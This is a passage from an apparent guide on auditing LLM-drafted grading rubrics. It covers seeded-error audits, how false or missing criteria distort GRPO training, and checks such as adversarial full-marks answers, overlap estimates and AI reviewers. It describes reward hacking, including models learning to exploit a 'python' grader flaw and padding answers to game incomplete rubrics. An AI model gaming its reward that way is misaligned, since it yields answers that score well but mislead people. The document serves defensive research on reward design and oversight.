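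An error in an evaluation is fairly easy to undo if the project has kept the answers, because it can correct the rubric and grade them again. Some results in *When Rubrics Fail* are encouraging about regrading, since the grader often recognized fabricated evidence and wrong treatment once a criterion mentioned them.

### An escaped error in training

In training, a model can learn to satisfy a false criterion, so the error may change its behavior as well as its score.

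One common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to the same question and compares their scores:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the paracetamol rubric has one error, which is that it awards 5 points for a 2-hour dosing interval. Four answers meet every other criterion. Three correctly say to wait 4 hours, and the fourth says 2.

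| | Three answers with 4 hours | One answer with 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the correct rubric | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Advantage | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Score with the false criterion | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Advantage | −0.58 | +1.73 |

The error reverses the direction of training for all four answers. *SetGRPO* (2026) describes how one wrong score affects the whole group by changing its average and standard deviation. A low weight offers little protection here. The advantages would be the same if the criterion were worth 1 point instead of 5, because the answers differ only on this criterion and the formula divides by the standard deviation.

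If all four answers had said 4 hours, they would all have lost 5 points, the subtraction would have canceled the loss, and the false criterion would have had no effect on the model's training. This may be common. In *RuACT* (2026), which trained a small model on medical questions, about 61% of the observed criteria were inactive, meaning the model's answers either all met them or all failed them. Some escaped errors will therefore do no direct harm, but an inactive criterion can become active later in training, when the model first writes an answer that meets it.

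#### What happens when criteria are wrong

The most direct experiment seems to be in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), which trained a model on deliberately damaged medical rubrics. Some rubrics had the sign of every criterion's points reversed. Others had half their criteria removed, or had vague or contradictory ones added.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that reversing the signs in rubrics cut the trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics did much less damage. A table in the original paper gives 4.3 for ordinary training on reversed rubrics and 8.2 for the paper's own method. The figures may differ because they come from different versions, but all three are very low.

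A simple model of reward errors helps explain the difference. If a grader accepts a share *a* of bad answers and rejects a share *b* of good ones, the learning signal shrinks by a factor of

J = 1 − *a* − *b*

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, J is 0.7, so the model still learns what the designers want, but more slowly. At J = 0 it learns nothing, and below 0 it learns the opposite. Gupta and Joshi suggest that reversed rubrics have a negative J, while incomplete ones still have a positive J. Drafting models do produce reversed criteria, as in the rubric for the woman at the rural health post, where half the criteria had the wrong sign.

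Models can tolerate a lot of random error. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that test results in most settings stayed close to normal when up to 30% of the reward labels were wrong, though its tasks had checkable answers and did not use rubrics. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that wrong labels did serious damage and that five newer training algorithms offered no significant protection. Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to the kind of error, since the more hopeful results come from random errors and the wrong labels in the second paper came from the model's own mistakes.

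One paper concludes that the worst errors are those a model can learn to trigger. In one experiment, the grader wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a false reward appeared only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

Like the "python" error, a false criterion rewards the same fault in every answer to its question. But the python rule applied throughout training, while a false dosing interval may appear in one rubric out of thousands. A single escaped error may teach the model one false fact or nothing. An error that the drafting model repeats across many rubrics is likely to do more harm, because it can teach a habit. An organizer should therefore look at which errors recur, as well as how many escape.

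*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that could become a habit. The task required an exact probability that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the supplied evidence didn't contain one. One criterion in an LLM-written rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", on the mistaken reasoning that no trials meant no chance of benefit. An answer with that figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no number scored 36.

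Qin and colleagues tested eleven drafting models on 150 such tasks. An attacking model could write an unsupported answer that scored at least as high as the honest one in 8% to 26% of the tasks, depending on the drafting model. The rates also depend heavily on who checks the answers. On 45 harder tasks, the same answers and scores gave a rate of 33.3% with one checking setup and 75.6% with another. Nobody trained a model on these rubrics, so the study shows that the wrong incentive exists but doesn't measure how much a model would learn from it.

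#### What happens when criteria are missing or vague

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe two rubric gaps that a model could exploit. In their first example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia, and it gets full marks because the LLM-written rubric checks only the capital's name. In the second, the rubric requires a definition of convergence without specifying what a correct definition must contain, so a wrong definition passes.

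Their system, RubricArmor, looks for such gaps before training. One AI agent writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. A second, which can't see the rubric, judges whether the answer has a serious defect. A third revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the bad answer scores lower and a reviewing agent approves the new criteria. The system repeats this for up to seven rounds.

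Yang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics gave a higher score to the better of two answers. The average over nine test sets rose from 70.1% with unrepaired rubrics to 77.1% with repaired ones. They then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 user questions. Before training, the smallest model had a length-adjusted win rate of 15.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's. Training raised it to 18.2% with unrepaired rubrics and to 24.3% with repaired ones.

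Training with the unrepaired rubrics improved 14 of the 15 results across the three models, so training with flawed rubrics can be better than no training. But LLMs judged all these results, and the paper doesn't report how many errors each rubric contained, so it can't show how much harm one missed error does.

In one of their comparisons, the attacking agent only described possible defects, without writing an answer that had them, and the average rose to just 71.7%. On one test set, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 69.1%, perhaps because the revised rubrics penalized good answers. A reviewer who thinks a rubric has a gap could therefore, before changing it, write a short bad answer that would get full marks.

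In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a less favorable result for incomplete rubrics. They trained a model on medical questions with a fairly reliable grader and had three stronger LLMs compare its answers with those it gave before training. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

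In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% was on criteria that check whether claims are true or penalize unwanted content. They suspect that this imbalance taught the model to write longer answers with more claims, some of them false. Their evidence is correlational, and they did not test whether adding the missing penalties would prevent the problem. Still, their finding is a good reason for audits of training rubrics to measure the catch rate for omitted warnings and prohibitions separately.

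Omitting less important criteria seems to do modest harm. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model using only the criteria marked essential, it scored 34.9% on HealthBench questions, compared with 37.2% with all the criteria.

None of these experiments trained a model on rubrics in which 2% of the criteria were realistically wrong. They reversed every sign, removed half the criteria or used whatever faults the drafts already had. The damage from 40 missed errors in 2,000 criteria is therefore unknown, and could range from nothing measurable to dangerous behavior on a particular topic.

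### What to do after an audit

An organizer should set limits before seeing the results, with separate ones for wrong and missing criteria and stricter ones for severe errors. The upper end of the estimated range is the figure to compare with each limit, because the middle of the range can look fine just by luck. The decisions might be as follows:

| Result of the audit | Decision |
|---|---|
| The upper estimate is within every limit for the intended use | Release the batch for that use |
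| Reviewers often miss one type of error | Arrange a second review for that type |
| The upper estimate is low enough for evaluation but not for training | Release the batch for evaluation only |
| Reviewers did badly, and the same pool approved earlier rubrics | Re-review earlier rubrics, starting with those that could do the most harm |

Suppose a project accepts up to 5% wrong criteria for a rough comparison of models but only 1% for training. In the worked example, the upper estimate is about 85 wrong criteria, or 4.3%, so the batch meets the 5% limit but not the 1% limit. If natural errors are only half as easy to find as seeded ones, even the central estimate is 7%, and the batch fails both. A project that doesn't know how much harder its natural errors are to find should allow for the difference in its estimates or set stricter limits.

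#### Second review

A full second review of 100 rubrics at ten minutes each takes almost 17 hours. If the second reviewer caught 60% of the 40 wrong criteria that the first reviewer missed, the review would remove 24 of them, which is about 42 minutes of work per error removed. The second reviewer is likely to miss some of the same errors, so the gain will be smaller.

A second review can take less time if it covers only the kinds of errors the first reviewers often missed. If they caught 90% of wrong thresholds but only 30% of deletions, the second reviewer can skip the thresholds and look for omissions, working from their own list of what a good answer needs. The organizer can then test this process with new deletions, because the second reviewer may be no better at finding them.

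#### Restricted use

A project can also use only part of a rubric. If reviewers were good at checking facts but poor at setting weights, the individual criteria might help people see where an answer fails, even if the total score is unreliable. For training, the project could hold back rubrics on dangerous topics until specialists have checked every line.

Training methods can limit how much a model learns from a flawed rubric, but they don't correct the rubric's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at every training step, so that the model can't keep exploiting the same fixed list. A criterion with a false dosing interval would then affect fewer steps, but it would still reward the wrong answer whenever it was present.

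#### Rubrics that the same pool approved earlier

A poor result also casts doubt on rubrics that the same reviewers approved before the audit. If they logged 240 confirmed corrections to wrong criteria in an earlier batch of 300 rubrics, a 60% catch rate would imply that the drafts contained 400 errors and that 160 remain, or about 0.53 per rubric, compared with 0.40 in the current batch. The real number could be higher, because reviewers may have been less careful when they did not expect planted errors.

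The organizer can seldom afford to recheck everything. They can start with the most used rubrics, those on subjects where a wrong criterion could injure someone, and those that contain the types of error the reviewers missed. If an earlier batch has no log of corrections, the formula can't give an estimate, so specialists will have to check a random sample.

If a project has already trained a model on the faulty rubrics, correcting them won't change what the model learned. The project should test the model on the affected questions and similar ones. In the paracetamol case, it would ask about dosing intervals for several drugs, since the model may have learned a general preference for short intervals. If the damage is serious, the project may have to retrain from a version of the model saved before it was trained on the faulty rubrics.

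### Why an audit can't certify one rubric

Sundell, Torkar and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical software can follow every step of the relevant standard and still not know how many faults remain. An audit can provide such a number for a batch of rubrics, but it doesn't show which rubrics contain the faults. In the worked example, an average of 0.4 wrong criteria per rubric escape review, and the rubrics with no errors have the same approval as those with errors.

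The number of errors a reviewer corrected in a rubric is not a reliable guide to how many remain. If errors are independent and equally easy to find, the two numbers are unrelated. If errors cluster, a rubric with many corrections probably has more errors left than one with few. But a rubric with no corrections may also have many left, because the reviewer may have barely read it.

A catch rate high enough to make each rubric trustworthy is hard to achieve and hard to prove. For 95% of the 100 rubrics to be free of wrong criteria, reviewers could miss no more than about five of the 100 errors in the drafts. Showing that their catch rate is at least 95% takes at least 59 seeded errors with no misses, and the organizer would still have to assume that natural errors are no harder to find than seeded ones.

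The organizer of the worked example could reasonably claim, "Reviewers corrected 60 wrong criteria in this batch and caught 24 of 40 planted ones. If the model's own errors were as easy to find as ours, between 15 and 85 wrong criteria remain among 2,000." The claim should include the drafting model, the subjects, the reviewers and the time they had. A new drafting model could make errors that these reviewers are worse at finding, so the organizer should run another audit before making the same claim about the new model's rubrics. Anyone who needs to rely on a particular rubric, such as a hospital that wants to test a chatbot's overdose advice, should have specialists check that rubric line by line.

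## What can a seeded-error audit not reveal, and which other checks help?

An organizer can plant only errors that somebody already recognizes as errors. Suppose a good answer to the paracetamol question should also say that very light adults may need a lower dose, but the drafting model, the expert, and everyone preparing the audit miss this. The organizer can't plant the omission by deleting a criterion on body weight, because no draft has one. An expert could catch 38 of 40 planted errors and still approve every rubric with this gap.

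Shared false beliefs are just as hard to detect. If everyone preparing the audit learned the same outdated dose, they will treat it as right and record a false alarm against any expert who corrects it.

Dropping every seed that specialists disagree about makes an audit fairer, but it leaves only the errors that people in the field most readily recognize.

Even a carefully prepared answer key can be wrong. For each of their impossible tasks, Qin and colleagues listed the claims that an honest answer could and could not make. An early list for a question about vitamin D and mortality accepted a flat statement that vitamin D does not reduce deaths, although the evidence was too weak to settle the question. They found and corrected this mistake after a trial run, but any mistake that nobody on the team recognized would remain in the key.

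### When the model knows more than the expert

Shared blind spots matter more as drafting models improve. The reviewing expert and the specialists who prepare the audit usually have similar training. If a model becomes better than all of them at a subject, the errors they recognize will tend to be ones it no longer makes. Experts could then keep catching 90% of the seeded errors while catching fewer of the model's own.

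An expert can also make such a model's rubric worse without the audit showing it. Suppose the draft correctly mentions a newly discovered drug interaction, and the expert deletes the line because they have never heard of it. If the specialists haven't heard of it either, they will count the deletion as a good correction.

Adding AI reviewers may not solve this, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer substantially more often if they were more accurate models or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as their capabilities increase, and that harder questions explained little of the trend. Neither result comes from rubrics, but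 a model that gets a fact wrong in an answer will probably get it wrong in a criterion too.

One direct example from rubrics is *RubricCraft*, in which Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attempt spreadsheet tasks and looked for differences between the attempts that the rubric didn't cover. In their illustration, a user asks for a column of totals. One attempt fills it with formulas and another pastes in the numbers. Both get full marks under a rubric that checks only the totals, though the pasted numbers won't update when the data change.

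With one attempt per task, the system repaired 30 of 259 rubrics. With attempts from three different models, it repaired 29, and only nine rubrics were repaired both times. AI agents then audited 19 of the repairs to rubrics that had passed the single-attempt check. They judged 11 to be improvements, four neutral and four harmful, and they found the benchmark's reference solution wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. So when several models' attempts conflict with a rubric, the reference solution may be wrong. But some of the harmful repairs made a rubric accept a mistake all three models shared. If the auditing agents shared other mistakes with those models, the real number of harmful repairs is higher.

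Only evidence from outside the group can correct an error that everyone in it makes. That evidence could be a calculation for a spreadsheet or a new trial for medical advice. When a guideline changes, an organizer can search the approved rubrics for the old advice and count how many contain it. The count gives a rough idea of how often everyone made the same error, but it covers only errors that someone has since corrected.

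### Write the criteria before seeing the draft

In independent drafting, the expert lists what a good answer needs before reading the model's draft, so the draft can't limit what they think of.

No published experiment seems to have measured how many omissions this prevents. It probably does not prevent all of them, because *EduPanel*'s experts scored each video before seeing the AI's scores and still caught only 44% of the planted errors.

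Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, tried something similar with a model in place of the expert. GPT-5.1 drafted five rubrics independently for each question. The team used these rubrics to rank answers from eight models and compared each ranking with one from an expert-written rubric, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best-looking single draft averaged 0.364 over four benchmarks, while all five drafts pooled averaged 0.402. The extra drafts helped, but the pooled rubrics had about 103 criteria each, compared with 21 for a single draft, so a person would have to remove many duplicates. All five drafts also came from the same model, so pooling them can't add criteria that the model consistently misses.

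Writing a full rubric for every question takes a long time, but listing five or six topics takes a few minutes and may catch most of the serious omissions. Writing one list for a whole field can also save time. In *APTER*'s medical experiments (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians wrote 50 general criteria, such as medication and dosage accuracy, first-aid guidance and risk warnings. For each question, a model picked the relevant ones and made them specific.

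A small model trained on these rubrics scored 50.5 on a set of 500 HealthBench questions, compared with 47.3 for the same model trained on rubrics written separately for each question. Each score comes from a single training run, and the two sets of rubrics differed in other ways, so this is only modest evidence for the shared list. Also, if the physicians who wrote the shared list forgot a topic, the model would leave it out of the rubric for every question.

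### What the overlap between two reviewers shows

If two experts review the same drafts without seeing each other's corrections, the organizer can estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, with 18 in common. The second expert found 18 of the first's 30, or 60%. If that expert finds 60% of all errors, then 24 is 60% of the total, and the total is 40. As a formula:

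total ≈ (first expert's finds × second expert's finds) ÷ finds in common

which here gives 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. Together the experts found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about four remain. Chance alone could put the total anywhere from 36 to about 46.

Unlike a seeded-error audit, this method uses the model's own errors, so it doesn't depend on planting realistic ones. It requires a full second review, plus specialists' time to confirm the errors and match the two lists.

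The formula assumes that finding an error doesn't make the other expert any more or less likely to find it. In practice, both experts will tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones. Here is an invented batch of drafts with 48 errors, in which each expert finds all the easy errors and a random quarter of the hard ones:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the drafts | 16 | 32 | 48 |
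| Each expert finds | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Both experts find | 16 | 2 | 18 |

The estimate is 24 × 24 ÷ 18 = 32 errors. The experts found 30 different errors, so the organizer would conclude that two remain when 18 actually remain.

Errors that neither expert can recognize are worse, because they don't affect any of the numbers in the formula. If the drafts in the first example also contained ten errors that came from a belief both experts share, the estimate would still be 40, and the experts would have missed 14 errors instead of four.

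The estimate can also be much too high. If one expert concentrates on doses and the other on omissions, they will find few of the same errors, which inflates the estimate. Organizers who plan to use the overlap should therefore give both experts the same instructions.

Seeds can help check the method. If the organizer plants 40 errors in the drafts and applying the formula only to those seeds gives an estimate of 30, the experts are missing the same ones. The estimate for natural errors is probably also too low. This check can't detect errors that come from a false belief the organizer shares with the experts, because the organizer wouldn't have planted them.

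### Test the rubric on answers

An organizer can also look for faults by checking how a rubric scores particular answers. This is well suited to finding missing criteria because it doesn't depend on an expert spotting the fault by reading the list.

#### Write an answer that gets full marks

Rubricon chooses the best of its five drafts and then adds missing criteria, partly by testing the draft on new answers. In one test, a model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion, and a reviewing model, which sees only the question and the answer, lists what is still missing. In another, much as in *RubricArmor*, a model writes answers with deliberate flaws that the rubric may miss, and the reviewing model lists the flaws. Rubricon turns the relevant findings into new criteria. The organizer deleted the overdose line from the paracetamol rubric, so an answer could get full marks without mentioning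 overdose, and the reviewing model might notice the omission.

Before these tests, the rubrics' agreement with the expert-written ones averaged 0.362. The bad answers raised it to 0.388 and the full-marks answers to 0.395. Removing weak or misleading criteria brought it to 0.408, and repeating the whole process brought it to 0.428. The strongest competing method reached 0.393. These gains are modest, and Tkachenko and colleagues still recommend that experts always review the result.

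When Rubricon is compared with expert-written rubrics, it gets no credit for finding something that the experts also missed. It can also delete correct criteria, because it removes any criterion that a weaker model's answers meet noticeably more often than a stronger model's. This rule usually makes sense, but if the stronger model wrongly recommends a 2-hour dosing interval and the weaker one correctly recommends 4 hours, Rubricon could delete the criterion requiring 4 hours.

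The system also deletes criteria that a weak or evasive answer could meet. In one example, the user's friend has a swollen throat and trouble breathing after eating peanuts. Rubricon removed the criterion against reassuring the user that it is safe to manage the situation at home, because an answer could meet it by saying very little. The rubric still required telling the user to call emergency services, and after this round of deletions its agreement with the physicians' rubric was 0.925. But that figure comes from ranking only eight answers. If none of them told the user to stay at home, removing the criterion would not have lowered the agreement, though it could matter when the rubric is used to grade a model that does give such advice.

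#### Damage a good answer

The opposite approach is to make a good answer worse and see whether its score falls. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu reversed the meaning of some sentences in answers, deleted others at random, or added irrelevant ones. They tested HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general questions.

Reversed sentences lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect. The researchers often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by even 25%. In training, such a rubric could let a model pad its answers with little penalty.

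Deletion is the most useful of these tests for finding missing criteria. If deleting the overdose advice from a good paracetamol answer doesn't lower its score, the rubric probably has no criterion on overdose. This works only for topics that the answers cover, so if no answer mentions low body weight, the test won't show that the rubric lacks a criterion on it.

Errors in *When Rubrics Fail* were more realistic. A model added one medical error to each answer without seeing the rubric, so the errors were not chosen to be ones the rubric already covered. Clinicians reviewed a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers and judged 80.3% of the errors serious enough to change a diagnosis or treatment. Yet both versions often received the same rubric score, and in one example a hundredfold overdose made no noticeable difference to the score.

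Rubrics did better when they checked specific facts. In a related test with very detailed rubrics, removing the fact-checking criteria raised the share of ties between correct answers and hard-to-spot wrong ones from 3.6% to 39%. A reviewer who replaces "gives accurate dosing advice" with the actual dose therefore makes the rubric depend less on the grader's knowledge.

#### Is the rubric or the grader at fault?

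If a damaged answer's score doesn't fall, the rubric may lack a criterion, or the grader may have misapplied one. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria while the answers stayed the same. The judge's verdict should have reversed too, but did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. With a grader like that, a correct criterion could look useless. An organizer should have a person apply the relevant criteria to a few of the damaged answers before changing the rubric.

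### Add AI reviewers

Paul Litvak's test in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* shows most clearly what several AI reviewers can do together. He listed 62 kinds of error, then planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set barely challenged the models, so he made the errors subtler, often by deleting a sentence.

Each system caught between 30 and 71 of the errors, and together they caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems. The general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 93 and cost up to about 40 cents each per paper, while one commercial service cost about $50.

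The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the statements on preregistration and on whether the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful human reviewer might have asked about the missing statements, but Litvak didn't test any human reviewers. If rubric reviewers have the same weakness, adding more models would do little to catch missing criteria, and the overlap between models would not reveal the gaps.

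Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured both catches and false alarms in *To Err Is Human*. Their checker uses GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in AI research papers and then to remove false alarms from its list. They planted 90 errors in copies of five papers they had co-written. The checker caught 60.0% of the errors, ranging from 66.7% of mathematical errors to 53.8% of wrong cross-references. With so few errors of each type, that difference could be due to chance.

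In 60 other papers, the checker flagged 316 possible mistakes, and the researchers judged 83.2% of them to be real. They checked the flags themselves, which could have made them generous. But the checker caught errors that a reviewer would need specialized knowledge to notice. Without a search tool, it flagged a paper that described a dataset as having 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. An AI reviewer could similarly help a cardiologist who has to approve a criterion on skin disease.

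APTER applies AI review directly to rubrics. One model, called the Auditor, sorts the draft's criteria into those to keep, modify or delete, and another model makes the changes. On 5,000 mathematics questions, the two models changed 93% of the rubrics, and the average number of criteria fell from 4.82 to 4.09. The problem the Auditor found most often, by far, was overlap between criteria. Training a small model on the revised rubrics instead of the originals improved its scores on four benchmarks by 2.4 to 5.0 points.

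Those gains suggest that the changes helped overall, but they don't show how many of the individual deletions were right. The Auditor sorts only the criteria already in the draft, so it can't flag a missing one, such as a criterion about overdose. Wang and colleagues later have experts examine cases where they disagree with the AI judge, and the experts can add missing criteria then. But an error that the experts and the judge both make won't produce a disagreement to examine.

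### Which checks to combine

The best combination depends on which faults would do the most harm:

| Main risk | Checks to combine | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| False facts or wrong thresholds | AI reviewers from different developers, with an expert checking their flags against references | Time spent on false alarms |
| Missing warnings | A list of topics written before the expert sees the draft, plus full-marks answers that leave things out | A few minutes of expert time per rubric and some model use |
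| Gaps that a model could exploit in training | Full-marks answers, damaged answers and a human check of some grades | Many model calls and some expert time |
| Beliefs that everyone on the project shares | Reviewers with different training, calculations and new research | Outside specialists |
| Experts who approve without checking | A seeded-error audit | Preparing, confirming and removing the seeds |

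The list of topics and one AI reviewer from a different developer than the drafting model are both cheap, so a small project could start with them. Two independent experts are worth paying for when a missed error could injure someone, even if the organizer doesn't fully trust the overlap estimate.

The other checks can improve a rubric, but only a seeded-error audit directly measures how well the approving expert catches errors. The audit becomes more useful when a project adds other checks, because experts may start to rely on them. Suppose experts catch 60% of the planted errors that an AI reviewer misses. If that rate falls to 40% on equally difficult errors once the experts see the AI's comments, they are probably leaving some of the checking to the AI. The organizer could then show them the comments only after they finish their own review.
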